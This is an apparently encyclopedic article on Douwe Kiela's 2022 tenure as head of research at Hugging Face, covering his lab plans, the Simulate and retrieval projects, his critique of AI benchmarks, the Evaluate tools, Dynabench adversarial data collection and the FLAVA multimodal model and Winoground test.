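# Douwe Kiela as head of research at Hugging Face, 2022

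## From Facebook AI Research to Hugging Face

Douwe Kiela is a Dutch-American researcher in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language. From January to December 2022 he led research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and writes free software for using them. He came from Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the basic-research lab of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, and he later co-founded the startup Contextual AI. He worked at Hugging Face almost entirely before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the wider public began to pay attention to language models.

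Kiela studied philosophy and cognitive AI at Utrecht, then took a master's degree in logic in Amsterdam and a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge. He joined Facebook in 2016 as a postdoctoral researcher. In 2020 he led the team that developed retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. He also led the development of Dynabench, a website where people try to trick AI models so that researchers can see how the models fail. Much of his other work was on multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images.

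FAIR did fundamental research inside a very large company, alongside teams such as AI Platform and AI for Product that worked on Meta's own services. Hugging Face was much smaller and odder. Its founders started it in 2016 to build chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*. Kiela said in Unusual Ventures' *How startup founders can shape the future of generative AI* (2023) that the product was a chatbot for teenagers to hang out with, and that the company changed course when the underlying technology, which it had given away, proved more popular than the bot. That technology grew into Transformers, a software library that began as a reworking of Google's language model BERT for researchers who used the programming toolkit PyTorch.

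By 2022 Hugging Face's business centred on the Hub, its website for hosting and sharing models, datasets and demos. Kiela described the company as "GitHub for machine learning", after the site where programmers keep and share code. The Hub depends on a supply of open models, which are models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. Their makers don't always publish the training data and code as well. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, was not open in this sense. Outsiders could send it text through OpenAI's servers and get text back, but they could not download or inspect it.

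People who download models need a way to choose between them, and the field relied on benchmarks for this. A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule. SQuAD, a familiar one in Kiela's field, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and a model's score reflects how closely its answers match those that people gave. The test set is static, so the questions stay the same as models improve. This makes it easy to compare this year's model with one from three years ago, but the test can become too easy to tell good models apart. Kiela had worked on this problem at Facebook and continued to work on it at Hugging Face.

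### The move

The dates of Kiela's move come from career records rather than an announcement. *Douwe Kiela*, his page on The Org, a site that collects professional histories, lists him at Facebook from October 2016 to December 2021 and at Hugging Face from January to December 2022. In Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview in front of a class there on 18 April, he likewise told the linguist Christopher Potts that he had "joined in January". He had also just become an adjunct professor in Stanford's Symbolic Systems programme, which combines computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology.

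His title varies a little from source to source. Potts introduced him as director of research. The June notice from CSAR (2022), a Cambridge society that had given him a student award in 2016, has "Head of Research", and so does most of what came later. As late as 29 August, 

 the notes to TWIML AI Podcast's *Multimodal, Multi-Lingual NLP at Hugging Face with John Bohannon & Douwe Kiela* (2022) still had him as "recently appointed", eight months into a job that lasted twelve.

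Kiela's reasons for changing employer are less clear than the timing. Potts did not ask about them directly. When Potts asked what the new post meant, Kiela said he was excited by his mandate "to build out a world-class research lab". He added that it was an interesting time to try, because many people were leaving big technology companies for more interesting work at startups. He attributed this to a job market that had loosened after the pandemic.

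CNBC reported on the departures on 1 April 2022 under the headline "Meta's A.I. exodus", and in May Business Insider profiled 12 researchers and engineers who had quit Meta for startups. Kiela was one of many who left, but that does not explain why he did. Meta's reorganisation does not explain it either, since Meta AI (2022) announced a new, decentralised structure for its AI teams in June, five months after he had gone. No fuller explanation from Kiela seems to be on record. He later argued forcefully that AI models should be open, but he did not give that as his reason for leaving.

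### How he wanted to run the lab

In the Stanford interview, Kiela rejected two ways of running a research lab. At FAIR, research was bottom-up, with people free to do whatever they wanted. He thought this led to "way too much politics", because researchers with separate agendas had to compete for the same resources. He associated the top-down approach with OpenAI and with DeepMind, Google's sister lab in London, and thought its constraints hampered creativity.

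Kiela's middle way was to let a project start once it had "critical mass", meaning that enough people wanted to work on the same thing to form a team. He would suggest some general directions and otherwise try not to influence people too much. He also wanted the projects to be large, and said that the lab did not want "to just write little papers".

Kiela was describing a plan three months into the job, and his sketches of the rival labs were his own impressions. The plan also may not remove the politics, because a project that needs critical mass has to win colleagues over, and their time is scarce in a small lab. Kiela put the group at 25 to 30 people, in a company of about 130. Spread evenly over the five projects he listed, that makes five or six people each, so a team could fail if one or two members changed their minds about the project.

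Distance made it even harder for teams to form by themselves. The company's staff lived in 22 or 23 countries and, Kiela said, were very active on Slack but not very active in meetings. He had opened a small office in a shared building in Palo Alto as an experiment, and was not sure he would keep it. He worried that video calls always have a purpose, whereas new ideas tend to come from aimless talk at the coffee machine. He was struggling to find an equivalent for his team.

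Kiela came to machine learning from a varied background and preferred to hire people who had done the same. He said he would much rather take someone who had done "a bit of philosophy and some weird stuff" first than someone who had studied only machine learning since their first degree.

The lab's research residency, which opened on 22 March, was similar in spirit. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing the 🤗 AI Research Residency Program* (2022), residents would spend nine months working remotely full-time alongside the company's researchers. Each resident and the researchers would choose a problem together, develop new techniques in the open and, with luck, publish the result. The company welcomed applicants from all backgrounds, including people long out of school, but they had to show that they could program and knew some calculus or linear algebra. Applications closed on 3 April. Kiela's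 old employer, Facebook AI (2019), had described a similar one-year residency that paired newcomers with its researchers.

### The five projects

Kiela told Potts that the lab had five big projects: BigScience, multimodal models, simulated environments, neural retrieval and AI ethics. He said "we" when describing them, as the head of a group naturally would, but he did not start or lead all of them.

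BigScience began in 2021, before Kiela arrived at Hugging Face. It was a year-long workshop in which more than 1,000 researchers from many institutions set out to build a large multilingual language model. The person at Hugging Face most closely associated with it is Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, who discussed it in TWIML AI Podcast's *Big Science and Embodied Learning at Hugging Face with Thomas Wolf* (2022). Yacine Jernite, another Hugging Face researcher and a former postdoc at FAIR, coordinated work on its data, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*. Kiela did not create the workshop's model, BLOOM, which came out in the summer of 2022, but it became his favourite example of openness.

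Kiela followed BigScience's difficulties closely. He told Potts that at the project's scale, nobody could guarantee that the training text was clean and free of private information. Crude filtering also caused problems. People used to discard any text containing words from lists associated with pornographic websites. Those lists included "gay", so the resulting model did not learn what the word meant.

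The ethics group handled questions like that. Kiela named one member, Margaret Mitchell, who had joined Hugging Face in 2021 after co-leading Google's ethical AI team. He said the lab used the group as an internal ethics review board "in a way", so its members advised on other people's projects as well as pursuing their own research. He wanted something short from ethics specialists, perhaps five rules that an engineer with no training in ethics could follow. He liked model cards, the documents that record what a model is for and where it fails, but thought nobody would read a long one. He wondered whether ethics could become a score with a minimum that developers had to meet, since developers like improving scores. But he recognized that it may not be possible to capture ethics in a number.

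#### Simulation

Kiela called the work on simulated environments a "moonshot, crazy idea project" that people would not necessarily associate with Hugging Face. It was about embodied learning, in which a software agent learns by acting in a virtual world instead of by reading text. This suited his view that machines would arrive at meaning in language only if many agents interacted in a shared environment. But Wolf was already talking publicly about embodied learning in March 2022, and he is listed first on the project's public result.

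That result was Simulate, a software library. Hugging Face's *Simulate documentation* says the problem was that most virtual worlds for AI research worked with only one simulation engine, the program that draws the world and computes how things move in it. Building a new world also often required programming languages that AI researchers did not know, and sharing one was awkward.

Simulate separated building a virtual world from running it. A researcher wrote a few lines of Python to create an empty scene and add objects, such as a floor and a sphere above it. The library stored the objects as a tree, with each object attached to a parent, and saved the scene in glTF, a standard format for 3D graphics. Other people could download the scene from the Hub and open it in a different engine. The default engine only displayed scenes. For physics, such as a ball that falls and bounces, users needed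 the game engine Unity. In the package description, Hugging Face promised physics support "soon" for two other engines, Godot and Blender.

The developers called Simulate a proof of concept, and it did not get much further. The citation lists seven authors, not including Kiela. PyPI, the public index of Python software, dates the last release to 1 December 2022. A later entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, a catalogue of research software, records seven versions, no release for more than two years and 96 downloads in the preceding month. Hugging Face returned to machines that act in the world with LeRobot, a robotics project for which its science team was releasing material in 2024, but that work shares only a general theme and a company with Simulate.

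#### Retrieval

Retrieval was much closer to Kiela's own research. A neural retrieval system turns a question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers best match the question's. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes its answer with those passages included in its input.

Potts asked Kiela to bet on which would better answer questions over the whole web, one giant language model that stores all its knowledge in its weights or a system with a retrieval component. Kiela chose retrieval, while admitting that he was biased, because he argued that it offers more control. Whoever runs the system can restrict its collection to Wikipedia, for instance, and treat Wikipedia as true. A reader can also see which passage an answer came from. With a model trained on text from all over the internet, he said, developers could only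 hope that it had memorised the right things and had no real way to control its hallucinations, the false statements it makes up.

He imagined large companies keeping one big, high-quality index that would contain most of the sophistication. They would add to it constantly and retrain it perhaps once a week or once a month. Each team would have its own "reader" model on top, small enough to retrain whenever the team liked.

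It is hard to establish how far Hugging Face got with its retrieval project. When asked whether the company would support such systems more fully, Kiela said "Hopefully", and that it was on the roadmap. He mentioned Nils Reimers, known for Sentence-BERT, a method for turning sentences into numbers that a computer can compare, but did not say that Reimers led the project. When Potts praised ColBERT, a retrieval model by the Stanford student Omar Khattab, Kiela suggested that Khattab, who was on the call, contribute the code himself. The project seems to have produced no release comparable to Simulate, which came out of the simulation work. Kiela built his next company around retrieval.

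#### Multimodal models, and a missing item

The multimodal project is the one most clearly connected to Kiela's earlier work. He described it as building on FLAVA, a model for text and images that "some of us" had made while still at Facebook. Wolf (2022), also at Hugging Face, likewise presented the extension beyond text as a direction for fundamental research, in *Challenges in Natural Language Processing research in 2022*. In April the team was still working out how to assemble a dataset that it could legally share.

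Evaluation is not among the five, which is odd because three of the six blog posts from 2022 listed on Kiela's Hugging Face profile are about how to evaluate AI models. Of the other three, one announces the residency, one discusses ethical principles in research, and one, from 29 November, advertises internships.

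## What Kiela thought was wrong with AI evaluation, and the tools his team built

Kiela's list had no project devoted to evaluation, but he gave a whole talk on it at AKBC, a conference on knowledge bases. His slides, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022), started from the remarkable scores that AI systems were getting on benchmarks. He reasoned that either the field had finished its work or it had "a measurement problem", and he was sure it was the latter.

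### The diagnosis

Benchmarks were saturating faster and faster. Models soon scored so high that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. In the Stanford interview, Potts recalled a chart from the paper on Dynabench that Kiela had led. Models took about 20 years to pass the estimated human score on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about ten on ImageNet, a set of photographs, and less than one on GLUE, a set of language tasks. But Kiela told Unusual Ventures that anyone who talked to a language model for more than a minute would know it was not close to human level.

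A model can score well without the skill being tested because datasets contain artifacts, accidental patterns that give the answer away. In natural language inference, a standard task, a model reads a passage and a sentence and decides whether the passage implies the sentence. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the sentences alone. It still got 75.4% right on ordinary crowdsourced data, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored about 59%.

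Kiela also distrusted the scores that developers reported for their own models, since small differences in the code that runs a test can change the result. *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 attempt to replicate 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for only 63% of them. Kiela told Unusual Ventures that a chief executive whose data scientists announce an amazing 10% improvement needs some way to check it.

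His statistical complaint was that the classic theory behind test scores barely applies to modern language models. The theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Under that assumption, a good score predicts good results on more examples from that source. But modern language models learn from vast amounts of text that doesn't resemble the test, and users steer them with prompts. Kiela told Potts about banks that had used sentiment classifiers trained on film or restaurant reviews rather than financial text.

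Leaderboards made matters worse by ranking models on accuracy alone. An engineer putting a model on a small device might give up some accuracy for speed, and others might care about fairness or legal risk. Kiela wanted models scored on all of these, with the scores combined according to the priorities of whoever was choosing a model.

In the last item on his list, Kiela wrote that people really care about whether a system can work with humans as they expect and in their best interest. He summed this up as "Helpful, harmless, honest" and added, "That is not what we are currently measuring." Better software can make an accuracy score more reliable, but the score still doesn't measure honesty.

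Much of this criticism was widely shared in the field. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes complaining about the faults of benchmarks as a tradition among machine-learning researchers. It also credits the basic method of training on one set of data and competing on another with driving the field's progress. So there was a case for repairing static tests instead of abandoning them, and most of the evaluation tools Hugging Face built in 2022 were meant to do that.

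### Evaluate

Evaluate is a free software library with more than 50 ready-made modules, so researchers don't each have to write their own code for the same calculation. Kiela is listed last of the paper's 19 authors, the usual place for a senior researcher. He closed his talk by saying his collaborators "deserve the credit".

The library has three types of module. A metric scores one model, for example by its accuracy. A comparison takes the answers of two models and tests whether they really differ. A measurement describes a dataset, such as the share of its entries that are duplicates.

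Each module comes with a documentation card, similar to a model card, that gives its purpose, the range of values it can return, code to copy, and its limitations. For instance, some metrics suit only certain languages because they rely on a language model. Cards can also help people choose a better metric. If 95% of emails are not spam, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate, so the F1 score, which accounts for missed spam and false alarms, is more informative.

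The field neglected comparisons more than the other types. Von Werra and colleagues randomly selected ten papers a year from two decades of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Over time, the papers used more datasets and metrics, but fewer reported whether their results were statistically significant. Ten papers a year is a small sample, so the trend is more reliable than any single year's figure.

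McNemar's test, one of the library's comparisons, shows what those papers left out. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and model A gets 20 more right than model B, a gap of two percentage points. The test ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong, because those questions don't favour either model. Say this leaves 60 questions, 40 that only A got right and 20 that only B got right. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 30–30. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

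(40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.7

Equally good models would produce a value at least this large only about once in 100 tries (p ≈ 0.01), which is decent evidence that A is better.

Now suppose the models disagree on 200 questions, and the split is 110 to 90. A still leads by 20 questions and two percentage points, but the sum comes out differently:

(110 − 90)² / 200 = 2.0

Two equally good models would produce a lead at least this large about 16 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.16). A lead of 20 is weaker evidence here because heads and tails often differ by that much in 200 coin tosses but rarely in 60. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy would show the same gap in both cases.

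Evaluate can also compute a confidence interval for a single score by bootstrapping. If a model got 800 of 1,000 questions right, the program draws 1,000 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval, which in this case would run from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

These methods account only for chance in the choice of questions. Retraining a model from a different random starting point can also change its score, and neither method accounts for that if it is applied to only one version of the model. Neither method can detect an artifact or a wrong answer key.

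### From a click to a leaderboard

With Evaluate, developers ran their own tests and reported the results. Evaluation on the Hub was an attempt at evaluation as a service, in which a third party runs the model and scores it. According to von Werra and colleagues, it made more than 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets available for free evaluation without coding. These figures count the models and datasets on the Hub, not the evaluations people had run.

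Kiela planned a live demonstration for his talk, using a dataset called dog_food. The user goes to the dataset's page, clicks "Evaluate model" and chooses one or more models. Many datasets have default settings, and for those that don't, the user also picks the task and the metrics. Hugging Face's system then downloads the dataset and the models from the Hub, runs the models and computes the scores. It also saves the individual predictions so other people can study the errors.

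A bot then opens a pull request, a public proposal to add the scores to the model's page. If the model's owner accepts it, the scores appear on the model card and on the dataset's leaderboard. Anyone can still find the scores in the pull request if the owner closes it.

That last step weakened the system because an owner could keep a poor result off the leaderboard, where most people would look, even though they couldn't hide it completely. The leaderboards also mixed these verified scores with self-reported ones, which Kiela had said nobody should trust. And because the system had to download a model to test it, it couldn't test API-only models such as GPT-3, a limitation consistent with Kiela's argument for open models.

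Von Werra and colleagues also acknowledged that most of the metrics were for text, and that most had been developed for English and other languages with plenty of data. The team described results from the service as "inherently reproducible", but was still working on identifiers to record which version of a metric and dataset had produced a score. Without those, someone repeating an evaluation after a code change might not be able to tell why the score was different.

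### The October additions

On 3 October the company extended the service to very large language models. Hugging Face's *Very Large Language Models and How to Evaluate Them* (2022) explains that a model with 66 billion parameters could take 35 minutes just to load. Anyone could now test a model of that size for free on 2,000 sentence-length examples in about three and a half hours.

The models needed no training on the task. The system attached each possible ending to a prompt, added up the log-probabilities the model gave the words, adjusted the totals and checked whether the correct ending scored highest. Hugging Face tested Meta's OPT models this way on WinoBias, a dataset about gender and occupations. An ending counted as correct if its pronoun went against the stereotype, such as "she" for a developer. Larger models chose the stereotyped pronoun more often, so they scored worse.

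Three bias measures followed on 24 October. Toxicity uses a hate-speech classifier to score text, regard compares how favourably a model writes about different groups, and HONEST counts hurtful endings to sentences about those groups. In Hugging Face's *Evaluating Language Model Bias with 🤗 Evaluate* (2022), Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell had the older model GPT-2 finish three sentences containing "he" and three containing "she". The classifier flagged one "she" ending and no "he" endings, giving toxicity ratios of 0.33 and 0. The example demonstrates the software, but three sentences per pronoun are too few to show much about GPT-2. Luccioni and Mitchell advised using several measures together and not treating the results as the "whole truth" about a model's bias.

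These measures were the closest the tools came to assessing whether a model was "harmless". No similar measure covered whether it was "honest", and the tests were still static. Kiela also kept making static tests, including Winoground, which checks whether models can match captions to pictures.

### Letting people attack the model

Kiela also kept promoting a more radical alternative, dynamic adversarial data collection. On Dynabench, his project from Facebook, people write examples meant to fool a current model, and other people check that the examples are fair. Researchers then retrain the model on the results and repeat the round. The sentences Kiela prepared for a live demonstration included a restaurant review, "I was served rather the opposite of haute cuisine." A person sees at once that the diner is unhappy, but a classifier may label the review positive because of the words "haute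 cuisine".

The process yields a validated model error rate, the share of human-written examples that fool the model and that other people confirm are fair. Kiela told Potts that this was much more meaningful than accuracy on "a usually very arbitrary test set". Dynabench's makers were less sure of the method when the site launched. *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a news item about Dynabench, quotes the site's answer to whether the method would work: "We won't know until we try."

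Kiela's best evidence was the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, which he had worked on at Facebook. They wanted to know what would happen after many rounds, since earlier studies had stopped after one to three. To make that feasible, they used only ten paragraphs from old books and one task, deciding whether a paragraph implied a sentence.

Three groups of crowdworkers wrote the sentences. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers in the last two groups earned a bonus when they fooled the model and others confirmed their answer. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences over 20 rounds of 550, and about 7,000 to 7,700 of each group's sentences passed the checks.

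The researchers then trained a model on each group's data and tested the models on roughly 1,000 examples that they and other experts had written without trying to fool any particular model. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data did better. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors. It got 84.4% right, which implies about 79% for the other model, while people averaged 93.2%. According to McNemar's test, the chance of so large a difference would be below 1% if the two models were equally good.

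The dynamic sentences were longer and more varied, and had fewer artifacts. They also helped a different kind of model, though less. It scored 85.8% with the dynamic data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. But on two other collections of examples, from outside the ten paragraphs, the three original models did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from.

Kiela gave Potts a more favorable account, saying that the method was cheaper, gave better data and "allows you to generalize better", and that if the result held up, people should stop collecting data in the standard way. The experiment supports him on the ten paragraphs but not beyond them. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, so the method saved money only by requiring fewer examples.

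Kiela also presented work led by Max Bartolo that made data collection more efficient by having a language model suggest questions people could use to fool a question-answering system. Compared with ordinary collection, the share of questions confirmed to have fooled the system rose from 0.63% to 6.08%, and the median time per example fell from 56.3 to 43.8 seconds.

### Bowman's objection

Samuel Bowman of New York University agreed that benchmarks were broken but thought adversarial test sets were the wrong way to fix them. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he called the method promising for training data but "unfixably broken" for making benchmark test sets.

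He considers a test made only of questions that model A gets wrong. Model A scores zero, and models similar to it also do badly. A model with different weaknesses scores higher, even if it makes just as many mistakes overall, because the test wasn't built from its mistakes. Even competent speakers make some mistakes, so the same method could give one of them 0%, which means it doesn't measure competence.

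Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such tests reward developers for making models different rather than better. The tests can also leave out entire skills that an existing model has mastered, so nobody would notice if a later model lacked them. Bowman recommended instead building hard test sets slowly, with careful workers and thorough checking.

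In the Stanford interview, Kiela said that his teams generally kept every example for training, including those that failed to fool the model, because throwing away data they had paid for would be a waste. Potts suggested that this answered Bowman's criticism. But Bowman did not object to adversarial training data, and Kiela's reply to Potts turned to test sets. He conceded that the test set for Adversarial NLI, an earlier project of his, contained only examples that had fooled a model, but defended it as a reality check for a field that was getting carried away by its scores.

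Bowman made the stronger argument, and the Wallace experiment also supports him, because its test set was static and its writers had no model to fool. But his objection does not rule out the validated model error rate, for which people make new attacks on each model. Bowman and Dahl even suggest that contests comparing how hard several systems are to fool could be useful alongside ordinary benchmarks. One weakness of the rate is that it depends on who attacks the model. In the Wallace experiment, some workers were better than others at fooling the same unchanged model.

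### What became of the tools

Evaluate still exists, but Hugging Face's current guide, *Evaluate on the Hub*, recommends LightEval, a library for testing large language models, as more actively maintained. The guide covers leaderboards, model cards and software libraries, but does not list the one-click service.

The nearest successor to that service is Community Evals, which Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced on 5 February 2026. A benchmark's dataset page can now host a leaderboard, and people can submit scores from evaluations they ran themselves. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the benchmark's owner specifies in a standard file how to run the test, and that the Hub keeps a history of every submission. Badges mark verified results.

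This gives up part of what Kiela wanted. Evaluation on the Hub let people rely on tests run on one company's machines instead of the developer's word, whereas Community Evals relies on results reported by many people and makes them easier to check. But the newer approach suits a time when many leading models are available only through an API, so Hugging Face could not download them.

The problems Kiela listed have outlasted his team's tools. Stanford University (2025) reported on research that found up to one in 20 benchmarks invalid. The EvalEval Coalition, which launched its own project for recording results in the same month as Community Evals, still describes results as scattered across papers, leaderboards and blog posts. Self-reporting also continues in a new form. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes a study of Chatbot Arena,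 where people vote on models' answers. The study found that OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tested many versions of their models and released only the best scores. Kiela recommended putting humans in the loop, but that doesn't help if a company can choose which results to publish.

Saturation has changed more. The research organisation METR measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration on several measures, but few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to study it.

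Kiela was right that tests would keep becoming obsolete, but in 2022 he saw high scores mainly as a sign that the tests were bad. METR needs new tasks because the models can do more of the work, and building those tasks is closer to Bowman's remedy than to Dynabench.

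## FLAVA and the plan for an open multimodal model

Kiela had a practical and a philosophical reason for wanting AI models to learn from more than text. The practical reason was data efficiency. He argued in the Stanford interview that a learner should need less data if it has several views of the same idea, such as a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog. He thought people depend on this and that machine learning had not yet made much use of it.

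Kiela's philosophical reason was his belief that a machine has to know something of the world as people experience it before it can understand what words mean. His example was the smell of coffee, which everyone on the call knew but which is very hard to describe. People never need to describe it because they can assume that everyone else knows it too. He thought a lot of language relies on shared experience like this. He made an exception for abstract ideas such as democracy, which may not be tied directly to the senses.

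Potts objected that people blind from birth can reason richly and accurately about colour words, so perhaps a model trained only on text could do something similar. Kiela replied that blind people still share an environment with everyone else, through hearing and the sense of their own bodies. A few connections like that let a learner attach some words to things and fill in the rest, but he didn't think it was possible to learn language without any.

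This is a good answer about blind people, but it settles little about machines. GPT-3 was already writing fluent English without any senses, so Kiela must have meant more by "learn language" than using it well. He didn't propose a test to distinguish a model that understands language from one that only writes it fluently. He also hedged, saying that machines might need less experience of the world than some people think.

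FLAVA handled text and images. Kiela wanted a single model that would eventually handle speech and video as well, and then perhaps computer code and 3D shapes.

### How FLAVA works

Amanpreet Singh, Ronghang Hu and colleagues presented the FLAVA model in a December 2021 paper, during Kiela's last month at Facebook. All seven authors worked at FAIR. Singh, Hu and Vedanuj Goswami contributed equally as lead authors, and Kiela is listed last.

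Most vision-and-language models at the time did well on only some tasks. OpenAI's CLIP processes an image and a text separately and compares them at the end. This works well for finding the picture that fits a caption, but less well for answering a question about a picture, because the question can't influence how CLIP processes the image. Other models combined words and images earlier and answered questions better, but their developers often ignored how well they handled text or images alone. Singh and colleagues wanted one model that could do all of these tasks.

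FLAVA consists of three transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, with one more list for the picture as a whole. The text encoder does the same with the words of a sentence. The multimodal encoder then processes both sets of lists together, so the numbers for the word "dog" can depend on the patches that show the dog.

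Five training objectives teach these parts different things:

- For contrastive learning, the model gets a large batch of images and captions. It learns to give each image numbers similar to those of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions. This lets the two separate encoders work together for search.
- For image-text matching, the multimodal encoder gets one image and one caption and learns to decide whether they belong together.
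- For masked multimodal modelling, the program hides blocks of the image and 15% of the text, and the model guesses what is missing from what remains of both. If the caption is "a [hidden] on a skateboard", the model may need the picture to tell whether the word is "dog" or "boy". For a hidden patch, it chooses an entry from a fixed visual dictionary instead of predicting the exact pixels.
- Masked image modelling is the same guessing game with images that have no captions.
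- Masked language modelling is the same game with text that has no pictures. These last two objectives are useful because most existing datasets contain only images or only text.

The order of training mattered. When the researchers started the whole model from random numbers, adding the unpaired images and text slightly lowered its average score, from 74.2 to 73.7. When they trained the image and text encoders separately first, the average rose to 75.9. They argued that a model must learn something about images and about language before it can learn how the two relate.

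For the paired data, the team combined nine public collections into 70 million image-caption pairs. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million pairs that it did not release. Singh and colleagues compared the models on 35 tasks: 22 with images, eight with text and five with both.

| Model | Training data | Images | Text | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 70M public pairs, plus unpaired images and text | 79.4 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 75.9 |
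| FLAVA, pairs only | 70M public pairs | 79.4 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 74.2 |
| CLIP, retrained | 70M public pairs | 76.1 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 61.5 |
| CLIP, as released | 400M private pairs | 82.6 | 50.5 | 67.3 | 66.8 |

Nearly all of FLAVA's nine-point lead over the released CLIP comes from the text tasks, which makes the lead less impressive. CLIP was a weak baseline on those tasks because its text encoder was designed to match captions to pictures. FLAVA still scored a little below the text-only BERT on all eight text tasks. On the other tasks the two models were about even, with CLIP three points ahead on image tasks and FLAVA nearly three ahead on tasks combining images and text.

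The comparison on the same 70 million pairs is better evidence for FLAVA's design, since FLAVA beat the retrained CLIP in all three areas. The additional objectives don't explain the whole gap, because a version of FLAVA with only the contrastive objective averaged 70.1, well above the retrained CLIP. Singh and colleagues attribute that version's lead mainly to a larger text encoder and a better way of spreading the contrastive training across many processors.

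### Winoground

In April 2022 Kiela and his colleagues published *Winoground*, a test on which FLAVA did badly. The paper (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lists Kiela, Singh and Tristan Thrush under Hugging Face, but according to a footnote the three did most of the work at FAIR, Kiela's previous employer, where FLAVA was also mostly produced. Thrush and Candace Ross contributed equally, and Kiela is sixth of the seven authors.

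Four experts put together 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that only checks whether the image contains plants and a lightbulb can't tell which caption is right.

The model rates how well each caption fits each image. Suppose it gives these ratings, which are invented for illustration:

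| Caption | Picture of plants around a bulb | Picture of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The model earns the text score if it rates the right caption higher for each picture, which it does (0.6 against 0.5, and 0.8 against 0.7). It earns the image score if it rates the right picture higher for each caption. It fails this test because it rates the second picture higher for both captions, giving the first caption 0.7 with that picture and only 0.6 with the right one. It therefore also fails the group score, which requires both.

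Random guessing would earn the text score 25% of the time, and likewise the image score, because each requires getting two 50-50 choices right. The group score requires the two correct pairings to get the two highest of the four ratings. There are six possible top pairs, so the chance is one in six.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
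| FLAVA, image-text matching | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| FLAVA, contrastive | 25.3 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

FLAVA's image score of 20.5 was the best of any model in the paper, but it was still below chance. A model can score below chance if it always favours one picture, because it then fails every time, while random guessing sometimes succeeds. FLAVA did better when it used its multimodal encoder, so mixing words and images early helped.

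These results complicate Kiela's argument. Even if machines need pictures to understand meaning, training on 70 million captioned pictures had not taught FLAVA to tell reliably which object surrounds the other.

Some failures had causes other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites research finding that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. It also points out that Winoground is awkward to run on newer models that write text, since they don't naturally produce a rating for each pair. The scores above are for models from 2022 and earlier, so they don't show what models can do in 2026.

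### A dataset that others could use

Kiela's team was "starting from scratch" with the data for its project to extend FLAVA at Hugging Face. He told Potts that he didn't want to be like OpenAI and build a dataset that the company would never share, and that other people had to be able to reproduce the results.

Copyright was the main obstacle. Kiela thought the law allowed more freedom with text but defined image copyright "pretty aggressively", which made images hard to distribute. For Winoground, the researchers had a licence from Getty Images to share the pictures for research. That was manageable for 800 images, but a large model needs many millions. When Potts asked how big the new model would be and when he could have it, Kiela replied that it was hard to say and that the model might take a while.

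The group published its ethical principles before it had a model. Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022), dated 19 May, is a charter for the multimodal project. Kiela's Hugging Face profile lists it among his articles, but the whole group presented it as its own, with help from specialists in ethics, data governance and privacy. They hoped early publication would draw criticism while they could still change their plans.

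The group listed misuses it wanted to prevent, including harassment, privacy and copyright violations, false information, and careless use in medicine, law, finance or immigration. It also adopted five values: transparency, open and reproducible work, fairness, self-criticism and giving credit.

That matches the five rules Kiela had wanted for engineers, but the values are too general to work as rules. The group acknowledged that the values could conflict, for example when sharing a dataset would expose people's private information, and planned to weigh such cases one by one. So an engineer still could not tell from the charter whether to publish a folder of scraped photographs.

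### OBELICS and IDEFICS

The project's main results came out after Kiela had left. In June 2023, *OBELICS*, by Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, described a dataset of 141 million English web pages with 353 million images. The dataset keeps each page's text and images in their original order, so a model can learn from a whole illustrated article rather than from single images with short captions, as FLAVA had.

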